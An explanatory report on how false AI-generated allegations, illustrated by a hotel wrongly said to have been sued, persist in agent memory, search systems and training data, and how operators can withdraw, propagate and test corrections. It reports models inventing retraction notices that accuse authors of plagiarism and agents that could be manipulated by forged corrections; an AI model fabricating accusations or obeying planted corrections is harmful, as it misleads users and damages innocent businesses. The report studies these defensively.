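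Deleting every note derived from a claim may still not be enough if other notes imply it. For *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), researchers wrote 456 secrets into simulated conversations, along with ordinary messages that together revealed the secrets without stating them. They then deleted each statement of a secret and everything derived from it. In the simplest memory design, which stores messages word for word, this reduced models' correct answers about the secrets from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when given all the surviving evidence, the same models worked out 96–99% of the secrets.

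These percentages depend on evidence that the researchers planted, so they don't show how often a deleted allegation would survive. But a booking agent could easily create similar evidence. It might move a customer from the Alder to the Mill and tell her that the Alder has a problem with disabled guests. If she replies, "Thanks for warning me about the Alder," her email enters the agent's memory as a new message from a customer. The agent may later treat that message as independent support for its own claim.

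### Recording why the agent believes something

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PACMI*) trace this problem to research that long predates language models. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described software that stores a justification with every belief. A belief is "in" while at least one justification for it holds, and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the software rechecks every belief that depended on it. In such a system, withdrawing the search note would make the discrimination note go out, then the booking rule, then the shortlist. The software keeps beliefs that are out, so it can restore them if a justification holds again.

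Johan de Kleer's version, published in 1986, instead lists every set of assumptions that would be enough to support a belief. Suppose the agent avoids the Alder Hotel because of the false answer and also because the hotel has cancelled three confirmed bookings. The booking rule would then have two entries:

$$\{\text{false answer}\},\quad \{\text{cancelled bookings}\}$$

Removing the false answer leaves the cancelled bookings, so the agent would continue to avoid the hotel, but for a legitimate reason.

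Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985) considered how much people should give up when new information contradicts what they believe. Their principle was minimal change: give up as little as possible. If K is a set of beliefs and p is the new information, the revised set is

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The first step, K ÷ ¬p, removes just enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply that p is false, so unrelated notes, such as the hotel's address and room prices, are kept. The second step adds p.

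But suppose p is "nobody has sued the Alder Hotel". A hotel can discriminate without being sued, so the discrimination note doesn't contradict p, and minimal change alone doesn't require the agent to drop the note. Truth maintenance does require this, because the note has lost its only support. An agent that only looks for contradictions could accept the hotel's correction about the lawsuit and still keep the discrimination note.

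### PACMI's method, applied to the four notes

PACMI adapts truth maintenance to notes in ordinary language. It stores the notes as a network in which a "supports" link runs from evidence to a claim, and a "used by" link runs from a claim to a decision. Each note has one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. When new evidence arrives, the system works as follows:

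1. It adds the evidence to the network and sets every note to active.
2. It picks up to six older notes that resemble the evidence. A language model classifies how the evidence relates to each one, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated.
3. Fixed rules check these classifications. Only an update or a contradiction can change a note directly, and only if the note doesn't depend on another older note.
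4. A note that the evidence updates becomes superseded. The system then follows the links outward. A "supports" link changes the next note to needs verification, and a "used by" link changes it to historical only. If several paths lead to the same note, it takes the state furthest from active.
5. When someone asks a question, the states raise or lower each note's rank, and the model answers from the top five. A separate check looks for questions that assume an outdated fact and gives the model the current one.

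Suppose the travel company adds a correction: "The lawsuit concerns the Alder House Hotel, a different business. Nobody has sued the Alder Hotel." If the system treats this as an update and has all the links, the four notes change like this:

| Note | Link that reaches it | New state | Adjustment to its rank for current questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search note | None; the correction changes it directly | Superseded | −0.22 |
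| Discrimination note | "Supports", from the search note | Needs verification | +0.04 |
| Booking rule | "Used by", from the discrimination note | Historical only | −0.10 |
| Shared shortlist | "Used by", from the booking rule | Historical only | −0.10 |

An active note gets +0.12, so the discrimination note loses only 0.08. If the memory holds few notes about the hotel, this one could easily remain among the five that the model reads. An operator would do better to withhold such a note until someone has verified it.

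The states also suit facts that were once true. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The Sydney note is still the right answer to a question about the past, so the system favours superseded notes for such questions. An employee who asks whether guests have ever sued the Alder Hotel might therefore get the false claim as a past fact. The software also has a state for contradicted notes and another that excludes derived notes from retrieval. These would be much better suited to an allegation that was never true, but the published tests didn't use them.

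Someone has to compile the shortlist again, because lowering its rank leaves the Alder missing. It also makes the agent less likely to suggest the three hotels that belong on the list.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past and one with an outdated assumption. PACMI answered 99% correctly, against 90% for the best competing method. The whole difference came from the questions with an outdated assumption, on which PACMI scored 97% and the other method 71%. Without its check for such questions, PACMI's overall accuracy fell to 83%.

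The evidence that following links improves answers is weaker. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six older notes, and the model read five entries at a time, usually including the new evidence. In a memory with thousands of notes, the model would be less likely to see the correction beside an outdated rule, so following links might matter more.

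The main limitation is that the benchmark gave the links to PACMI but not to its competitors, so PACMI didn't have to work out that a booking rule came from a search answer. The cases also had chains of only two links, whereas the shortlist is three links from the search note. If an agent records each link correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the correction reaches the shortlist about 73% of the time (0.9³).

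### Where the links could come from

An agent could state which notes it used each time it writes a new one, but it might leave some out. Ameur and colleagues propose a safer rule, in which the software lists as sources everything the model could read when it wrote the note, so the model doesn't have to judge what it used. The records then link the false answer to every later note it influenced, as long as no information bypasses the software and no other source repeats the allegation.

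The disadvantage is that the rule also catches innocent notes. If the agent records a customer's wish for a ground-floor room while the Alder story is in view, that note counts as derived from the story. For a note with f original messages behind it, the chance of surviving when the operator deletes a random share p of all messages is approximately

$$(1-p)^f$$

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a note that rests on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one that rests on 180 has only a 16% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the model's notes when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it read four messages at a time. The notes made from four messages at a time also led to more accurate answers.

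The agent can rebuild erased notes from the messages that remain. When models did this in the same experiments, their answers became about as accurate as they had been before the erasure. The booking agent could likewise restore its note that the customer wants a ground-floor room without restoring the claim about the Alder.

Zhao and colleagues' method, MemoRepair, combines these steps. It first withdraws every affected note so that the agent can't act on one during the repair. It then rebuilds notes from the remaining evidence and the correction. It puts a note back into use only if the note passes a check and everything it depends on has also been repaired. To save money, it selects the repairs that offer the most value for their cost.

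In tests on tool use, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the repairable notes after corrections. Trying to repair every note restored 48.8% but used almost twice the resources. No invalid note remained in use, but that follows from the design, because the researchers gave the method a complete record of which notes influenced which. With such a record, the travel company could withdraw all four notes about the Alder, add the correction and rebuild the shortlist from current information about every hotel.

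### Whether an agent acts on new information

A travel company without such a record might add the correction and hope that the agent works out the rest. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. In each scenario, a later message implies that an earlier one no longer holds. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then mentions months later that they have broken a leg.

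Each scenario had three questions. The first was a direct question about whether the old information was still true. The second was worded as if it were, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third was an ordinary request that required the new information, such as a plan for the week's commute. In half of the scenarios, the later message was about the same subject as the earlier one, such as where the user lived. In the others, as with the broken leg, the model had to connect two different subjects.

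The best standard model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. The memory products got only 5.1% to 17.8%, partly because they all used GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model. The researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, used the same model but reached 68.0%. CUPMem decides whether each older note still holds when new information arrives, rather than waiting until someone asks a question.

| System | Subject of the change | Recognised the change | Rejected the false assumption | Acted on the change |
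|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| | Different | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem | Same | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| | Different | 89% | 75% | 43% |
| mem0 | Same | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| | Different | 3.5% | 0% | 6.5% |

The last column matters most for the hotel because a booking is an action. CUPMem was good at recognising outdated information but often failed to use what it had recognised. Similarly, an agent might confirm that nobody has sued the Alder Hotel and still leave it out of a customer's options. The travel company should check the agent's bookings as well as its answers.

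The hotel's correction would be explicit, so it should be easier to handle than a hint about a broken leg. Models released since this test may also do better. But the memory product LightMem often failed even after finding the outdated note. When it received new information, the outdated note was among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

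An agent's notes can stay wrong even when its own observations contradict them. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that rewrote its notes after every step of a simulated science task. The model recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance, although its observations repeatedly showed that it was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. It corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot. Later it got the location wrong again, and the claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared without being corrected.

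The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors occur. But it illustrates why an operator should recheck the Alder notes after the agent has rewritten its memory a few times. Even if the false claim no longer appears, a vague note such as "possible problems at the Alder" could remain and lead the agent to book elsewhere.

In *TEPA* (2026), an agent that couldn't revoke old notes performed worse than one without any memory when earlier information had completely reversed. In a separate test on changed facts, revoking outdated notes raised accuracy from 63% to 89%. A rule of always keeping the newest value did equally well in that test. But that rule could restore the allegation against the Alder Hotel if the agent retrieved the same false answer a day after the correction.

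### Notes that keep their sources

A correction is easier to apply if the agent can check how it reached its conclusion. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with simple shopping sums. In one, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. A planted message gives the cost of the pens as $27, so the model gets a total of $55 instead of $46.

The model then starts a new session with only a short note from the first. The note contains either the prices and quantities or only the wrong total. The user says that the subtotal for the pens is wrong but doesn't give the right figure. With the shortest notes, the two models that Kwon tested most fully found the right total 99% to 100% of the time when they had the prices and quantities, and never when they had only the wrong total. Adding filler text to the notes with only the wrong total made no difference, so the failures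 weren't due to the notes' length.

Having no note was safer than having a note with the wrong total. With no note, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 always declined to answer. With the wrong total in the note, Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 4.3 57% of the time. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both situations when they were allowed to, but when Kwon required them to enter a number, they repeated the wrong total from the note in 72% to 100% of cases.

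Booking software could create the same problem by requiring an agent to mark each hotel as "accessible" or "not accessible". An agent with only the discrimination note would probably choose "not accessible", whereas an "unknown" option would let it record that it has no evidence. Kwon tested retail agents with and without the option to pass a case to a person. GPT-5.4 always passed the case on when it could, but without that option it made the wrong exchange 79% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused to act when it lacked the option, but the other advanced models often made the wrong exchange.

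Errors spread when a model writes each note from the previous one. Kwon planted an error at the start of a chain of eight running totals, and about seven of the eight came out wrong. A correction at the end never worked if the notes had kept only the totals. Corrections worked much more often in short chains if the notes had kept the purchases, but they also failed at eight steps, because the purchases no longer fit within the 200-character limit.

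Existing memory products often lose the source. Claude models answering from notes written by mem0 recovered the right total 11% to 12% of the time. The same models succeeded 86% to 88% of the time with notes produced by a one-off instruction to keep the source and drop the conclusion.

An agent can't calculate whether a lawsuit exists, but its note can record where the claim came from, such as "AI search answer, 3 November, about the Alder Hotel. Linked newspaper story names the Alder House Hotel." With this note, the agent or an employee could spot the mix-up before the hotel complained. The agent should save the relevant sentence along with the link, in case the page disappears.

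The wording of the correction matters too. When Kwon supplied the right total instead of only pointing to the error, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always accepted it, even when their notes contained only the wrong total. Opus 4.8 accepted it 22% of the time and otherwise declined to answer, perhaps because it had no way to check the total. The hotel should therefore state that the lawsuit concerns the Alder House Hotel and include evidence, because an agent told only that its information is wrong would have to work out the correct fact itself.

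### Deleting a note or marking it as withdrawn

Deleting the four notes doesn't stop the agent from learning the false claim again, and it erases the travel company's record of what happened. If the hotel asks why bookings stopped in November, the company may be unable to explain. Wang and colleagues saw a similar loss in a system that overwrote old notes with new ones. It answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

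Marking a note as withdrawn preserves its history. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that never overwrites a note. Labels show which version is current, and searches skip withdrawn versions unless someone asks for them.

But marking an allegation as withdrawn works only if every program that reads the memory takes the mark into account. An agent that reads "Disabled guests have sued the Alder Hotel (withdrawn)" may drop "withdrawn" when it later condenses the note. A visible wrong conclusion can also mislead a model that has the right information. In Kwon's test, Llama 3.1 8B found the right total every time when the note gave only prices and quantities, but 95% of the time when the note also included the wrong total. The Claude models did not have this problem.

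An agent can also keep both the allegation and the denial. *StateFuse* (2026) reports that agents were safer when their memory showed contradictions and let them decline to act than when it reduced conflicting claims to one answer before anyone had checked them. Like publishing a company's reply, this suits a real dispute but not an allegation that a model made up.

It seems best for the agent to read only a plain correction, such as "The Alder Hotel and the Alder House Hotel are different businesses. The lawsuit over disabled access concerns Alder House." The company would store the withdrawn notes, with the reason and the date, in a log that ordinary searches don't reach. Before the agent saved a damaging note about any business, the software would check it against the log. It could reject a withdrawn claim if it came from the same source, and send it to a person for review if the source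 was new.

The log entry has to be narrow enough to let through reports of a real lawsuit filed later. None of these experiments tested such a log, and whether it worked would depend on recognising the same allegation in different words.

### Who can reach a private memory

Controls such as ChatGPT's memory settings and Anthropic's editable memory files let users and operators change stored notes, but give little help in finding what an agent derived from those notes. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that developers can typically delete prompts, whole sessions or individual facts in a summary, but that this doesn't remove information derived from them. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), many research systems don't delete notes and only let unused ones fade, so the right query can still retrieve them.

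Deleting a note may also leave copies of its text in storage. When Ameur and colleagues tested mem0 on six messages that contained three secrets, they searched for the secrets and deleted every matching note. The agent's active notes no longer contained the secrets, but all three were still in the stored files, partly because mem0 copies deleted text into a history database. That copy is mostly harmless to the hotel and could help the travel company trace what happened, but the company should make sure that no agent can search it.

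The hotel can't change any of these notes itself, and everyone who can has a reason not to:

| Who | What they could correct | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Notes in their own account | They don't know that a hotel is missing |
| The travel company | Its agents' notes and the shared shortlist | It may not know that the notes exist, and may be unable to read customers' private notes |
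| The maker of the memory software | The tools for tracing and withdrawing notes | It may have no access to its clients' data and no way to judge the complaint |
| The hotel | Its own website and its listings on booking services | The agent may apply its booking rule before it reads them |

The travel company is in the best position to act. If it can't let employees read customers' private notes, it could have software search every account for the false claim and withdraw matches automatically. If its agents can only read the shared shortlist, the company also has to correct that itself. An owner who suspects a problem should ask the company to check its agents' notes and recommendations, and send the same evidence they would send with a complaint about a search answer.

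An agent that accepted corrections from anyone would be easy to manipulate. A hotel that has turned away disabled guests could post a false denial on its website, and the agent would erase its warning. Kwon found that advanced models resisted a fabricated source or sustained pressure from a user at least 90% of the time, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did so at most 27% of the time. An agent should therefore check any correction it finds on a web page, and only the operator or a source the operator trusts should be able to withdraw a note.

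The travel company can also help businesses that never learn about such notes. It could have its agents recheck, for example every 30 days, any note that leads them to avoid a company, and stop using the note if they can no longer find a source that supports it. The booking agent would then have to look up the Alder Hotel again, even though it never books a room there.

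## Reaching the copies and testing whether a correction holds

By the time the search service and the travel company have corrected their systems, others may have copies of the false claim about the Alder Hotel. A customer may have forwarded the answer, a blogger may have quoted it, and another booking company's agent may have saved it. Credit bureaus, organisations that hold personal data and scientific publishers already have rules for getting corrections to those who received the original claim.

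### Credit reports and personal data

American credit bureaus sell lenders, landlords and employers reports on people's debts and payments. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives a bureau 30 days to recheck an item that someone disputes, or up to 45 if the person sends more relevant information in that time. Within five business days, the bureau must tell whoever supplied the item about the dispute. It must delete or correct any item that is inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable.

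The law also covers copies and errors that come back:

- The person can have the bureau notify anyone they name who received the item in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for a job.
- The bureau may put a deleted item back only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate. It must then tell the person in writing within five business days.
- The bureau must have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing.

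The Alder Hotel can't use these rules, because the Act defines a consumer as an individual. The contractor in *Dun & Bradstreet* had the same problem. The agency sent a correction to the five subscribers who had received its false bankruptcy report, but refused to tell the contractor who they were, so he couldn't call them to make sure they had read the correction.

The GDPR protects only individuals. Article 19, which is also in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, requires an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data to tell each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who the recipients are.

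### Retracted papers

Scientific publishers rely on public records more than on individual notices. Journals retract, or withdraw, papers because of errors, misconduct or other serious problems. Crossref, a non-profit that registers scholarly publications, bought a large database of retractions in 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page, the database grows every working day and includes many retractions that publishers never reported to Crossref. Programs can read the retractions for free, and a linked file gives the reasons. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends how publishers should label retractions and pass them on, but compliance is voluntary.

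These records protect readers, and they would help a company only if a journal retracted a paper that made a false claim about it.

Many authors still cite papers after they are retracted. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 397 randomly chosen retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation dated a year or more after the retraction. The citation database marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so most authors could easily have found out. But the typical paper had only one such citation, and some authors may have cited a paper to criticise it.

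Wikipedia's editors are slow to correct citations of retracted papers. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,181 of them in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Editors tended to fix them sooner when a bot had flagged them. This suggests that a public record works better when software uses it to flag each copy, though it doesn't prove that the flags caused the repairs.

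### Language models that rely on retracted papers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 well-known papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. It wrote 30 reports on each paper, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or concerns. They also asked it about 61 claims from retracted papers. About two-thirds of the time, it answered that the claim was true or probably true.

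Asking a model directly about a retraction doesn't help much if it can't search. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three downloadable models about 161 prominent retracted papers. The models missed 82% to 88% of the retractions, although journals had announced all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

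One likely reason is that the retraction notice and the retracted paper are separate documents. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A developer could similarly collect a blog post that repeats the allegation against the Alder Hotel and miss the page that corrects it.

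Search tools can cite fewer retracted papers if they use retraction data. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test based on 21 retracted papers. In June 2025, the research tool Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning. By August, the company had added retraction data from several sources, and the tool cited five.

Clear labels also help models choose between two versions of a text. Gracia showed five models 59 passages of EU law, each in its original form and with an official correction. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time. The test was easy because the prompt stated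 which passage was the correction. It also didn't measure the effect of such labels in training data.

Private copies are harder to reach. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian Aaron Tay points to retracted papers that users upload to AI tools as PDFs. Similarly, a travel agent who saved the false answer about the Alder Hotel as a PDF could upload it months later, and the AI tool might treat it as reliable.

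### What a retraction record could contain

A retraction record for AI systems would identify a company and a claim, because a newly generated answer has no permanent address. The Alder Hotel's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | The Alder Hotel's registered name, company number and address |
| Withdrawn claim | Disabled guests have sued this company |
| Correct statement | The lawsuit over disabled access concerns the Alder House Hotel, a different business |
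| Reason | An AI answer attached a report about another company to this one |
| Decision | The operator's name, the date and a way to challenge the decision |
| Limits | Does not cover any other lawsuit, including one that guests file later |

As with an agent's withdrawn notes, only the software that checks answers should read the full record, and the model should see only the correct statement.

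No existing format quite does this. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web pages, has a *correction* property that links a published work to its correction, but it is still at a trial stage. Full Fact's *Describing corrections, retractions and fact checking interventions* proposes recording them alongside fact checks. Both approaches work better for an article that an editor has amended than for an allegation that a model generates anew each time.

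### What happened to ClaimReview

The closest large-scale precedent is ClaimReview, a set of tags that fact-checkers add to their articles so that software can read which claim they checked, who made it and how they rated it. Fact-checkers have used it since 2015 and tagged more than 250,000 fact checks, according to Poynter (2025), a journalism non-profit. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) reports that people in the EU saw fact checks in Google's results more than 120 million times in six months of 2024.

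In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying these tags in search results, along with six other types of markup. It said they were not commonly used in Search and no longer gave users significant additional value. Fact-checkers had received no warning, and Full Fact objected that readers would now see fact-checks as just another search result.

The tags still exist, and programs can search them through Google's *Fact Check Tools API*. Poynter reports that some fact-checkers use them to supply information to chatbots. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that fact-checkers tagged about 38,000 articles in the first five months of 2025, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. Google's announcement can't have caused that decline, because it came afterward.

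ClaimReview shows that hundreds of independent organisations can share one format, but also that a voluntary format depends heavily on a few large companies. If Google or OpenAI stopped reading retraction records, the Alder Hotel's record would remain online but have very little effect.

### Telling the people who received the claim

An operator can notify recipients only if it knows who they are. Hochschule Pforzheim's *GDPR Requirements*, a guide for software developers, concludes that complying with Article 19 requires a list of recipients and a way to contact each one. An AI search service could keep a similar list of who received answers that accuse a named business of wrongdoing.

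This would be fairly simple for business customers. If the travel company's agent received the false answer through a company account, the search service could send the company a notice citing the original answer's reference number. If the agent had saved that number, the company could use it to find the search note and everything the agent had derived from it.

Logging individual users carries a greater privacy risk. A record that someone asked whether the Alder Hotel is accessible suggests that this person, or someone travelling with them, is disabled. An employee could misuse the log, a hacker could steal it, or a court could order the service to hand it over. Keeping everyone's questions for years would be hard to justify just to correct a few answers about hotels.

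The service could reduce the risk by logging only accusations against named businesses and deleting the entries after six months, the period that American credit law uses for most reports. It could also send the notices itself and tell the hotel only how many accounts it had notified, so that the hotel would know the correction had gone out without learning who had asked about wheelchair access.

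A service can avoid the log by publishing retraction records that other companies' software can check. But this doesn't reach a customer who read the false answer once and booked elsewhere, or a company that never checks the records. It seems best to notify business customers directly and publish records for everyone else. The service still won't be able to reach most people who searched without signing in.

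### Preventing a silent return

A false claim can come back when a search service crawls the web again or a developer releases a new model, without anyone deciding to restore it. American credit law deals with a similar problem by requiring that the supplier certify the information and that the person be notified. AI operators could adopt a version of this rule, but a fabricated allegation has no supplier to certify it.

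An operator could instead treat the claim like an agent's withdrawn note, blocking it if it comes from an already rejected source and having a person review any new source. If the reviewer accepted a new source, the operator would tell the hotel which one so the hotel could respond.

Before releasing a new model, the developer would test it for every claim the developer had agreed to withdraw. If a claim came back, the developer could correct the model again or filter the claim from its output.

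Credit law requires unverifiable items to be removed. Applying that rule to AI answers would be risky because it would remove some true complaints. A lender usually has records of a debt, but a guest whom a hotel turned away may have no proof.

### Forged retractions

ClaimReview has a partial safeguard against forgery. To add tags through Google's tool, a user must have access to the website's Search Console account, so a stranger can't use the tool to add fact checks to a newspaper's site. But the tool checks only who controls the site, so a dishonest hotel could prove that it owns its website and then publish a false retraction there.

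AI systems should therefore accept a retraction record only from the operator that made the statement, the publisher of its source, or a court. Each record would need a digital signature, which lets software confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it. The issuer should be able to revoke a record if new evidence shows that the accusation was true.

Models can also invent retractions, which are new false allegations against the papers' authors. In Thelwall's test, models given the full text wrongly described valid papers as retracted 55 times, about 0.1% of their usable answers. One wrote a detailed notice that accused a paper's authors of plagiarism and cited a journal that had not published it. A system should therefore look up retractions in a trusted record and never rely on the model's memory.

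### Why one clean answer proves little

One accurate answer after a correction is weak evidence that the correction holds, because AI answers vary by chance. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, and asked every question twice (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). Depending on the tool, 2.7% to 25.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

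A larger test can put a limit on how often the claim returns. If a system repeats it at a rate p, the chance of seeing no repeats in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well once n reaches about 30.

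| Trials without a repeat | Highest rate still plausible | Repeats in 10,000 queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

After 300 clean trials, the true rate of false answers could still be 1%, or 100 in 10,000 queries. To rule out more than 10 in 10,000, an operator needs 3,000 clean trials.

An operator must not rerun a failed test until it passes. If the true rate at which a system repeats the allegation is 1%, a run of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no repeats. An operator that runs this test 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one run with no repeats. The operator should set the number of trials beforehand and report every run.

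The trials must also be independent. If a cache returns the same stored answer 300 times, the operator has tested only one answer. The operator should bypass the cache to test the model and search process, then check the stored answers separately.

A person or program also has to recognise the claim when it returns. If a checking program misses 20% of repeats, 300 clean results are still consistent with the claim appearing in up to about 1.25% of answers, because the program effectively examines only 240 of them. The operator can measure how many repeats the program misses by giving it answers known to contain the claim.

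The checker also has to distinguish between making an accusation and correcting one. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research systems that penalises them for using a retracted paper as evidence without a warning, but not for neutrally discussing its retraction. Likewise, the checker shouldn't count "That lawsuit concerns the Alder House Hotel" as a repeat of the allegation, but it should count a vague warning. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that when researchers questioned chatbots again after three months, some called papers "worth double-checking" instead of saying whether they had been retracted. A similar hint about a lawsuit could still put off customers of the wrongly accused hotel.

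### Wordings, languages, versions and memories

The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of query the operator tested. Suppose one customer in ten asks about discrimination at the Alder Hotel, and the false claim appears in 10% of those answers but in no others. The overall rate is 1%. An operator could ask "Is the Alder Hotel accessible?" 300 times, or even 30,000 times, and never see the claim. If it asked about discrimination 300 times, it would expect to see the claim about 30 times. Wording also mattered in Wolf River's case, where different searches produced different false claims about lawsuits.

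Each language needs a separate test because each has its own web pages. Gracia studied errors that occurred in only one language version of an EU law and that the EU had since corrected. Other web pages still reproduced at least 11.0% of the Italian errors, but only 2.4% of the French ones. A German travel site could still carry the story about the Alder Hotel after every English page had corrected it.

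Each model version that customers can still use also needs its own trials, as do agents with old notes. The operator should restore these agents' saved memory to the same state before each trial. Otherwise, an agent may write a correct note during the first trial and read it in the next 299. The operator should also count how often the agent offers the Alder Hotel to suitable customers.

Testing four groups of wordings, three languages, two model versions, and agents with and without old notes requires 48 combinations. At 300 trials each, the operator needs 14,400 trials, which would cost $144 at one cent per answer. With only 30 trials per combination, it would need 1,440. If no answer repeated the allegation, the average rate across all 48 combinations would be at most about 0.2%, but the rate for any one combination could still be as high as 9.5%.

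### Testing for overcorrection

A system that refuses to discuss the Alder Hotel would pass every test for the false claim. The operator therefore also has to check that the system still provides true information, including true allegations against companies with similar names.

Corrections can easily spread to the wrong target. Retraction Watch describes a test in which researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. The list included retracted and valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with many retractions, and valid papers by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes.

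These error rates are far higher than the 0.1% in Thelwall's test, which used ordinary papers from eight journals. The models and prompts also differed, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that an operator will miss much of the damage if it tests only unrelated subjects. It should ask about facts close to the correction:

| Test | What the system should still do |
|---|---|
| Ask who sued the Alder House Hotel | Report the real lawsuit by disabled guests |
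| Ask about the Alder Hotel's rooms and prices | Give accurate details |
| Ask what guests dislike about the Alder Hotel | Report real complaints from reviews |
| Add an invented report of a new lawsuit against the Alder Hotel to a private test index | Report the new lawsuit as an allegation |

The last test uses an invented report of a lawsuit to check whether the correction would hide a real one in future. The operator must keep the invented report off the public web and delete it afterwards, or the test could start a new false allegation.

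The 3/n bound is less useful here because the system probably made some mistakes about these subjects before the correction, so the operator should compare results from before and after. Suppose the system correctly described the Alder House lawsuit in 288 of 300 trials before the correction and in 270 of 300 afterwards. Its accuracy has fallen by 6 percentage points, from 96% to 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the fall. The correction has probably damaged true information about the other hotel, and the operator should narrow the correction and run both sets of tests again.
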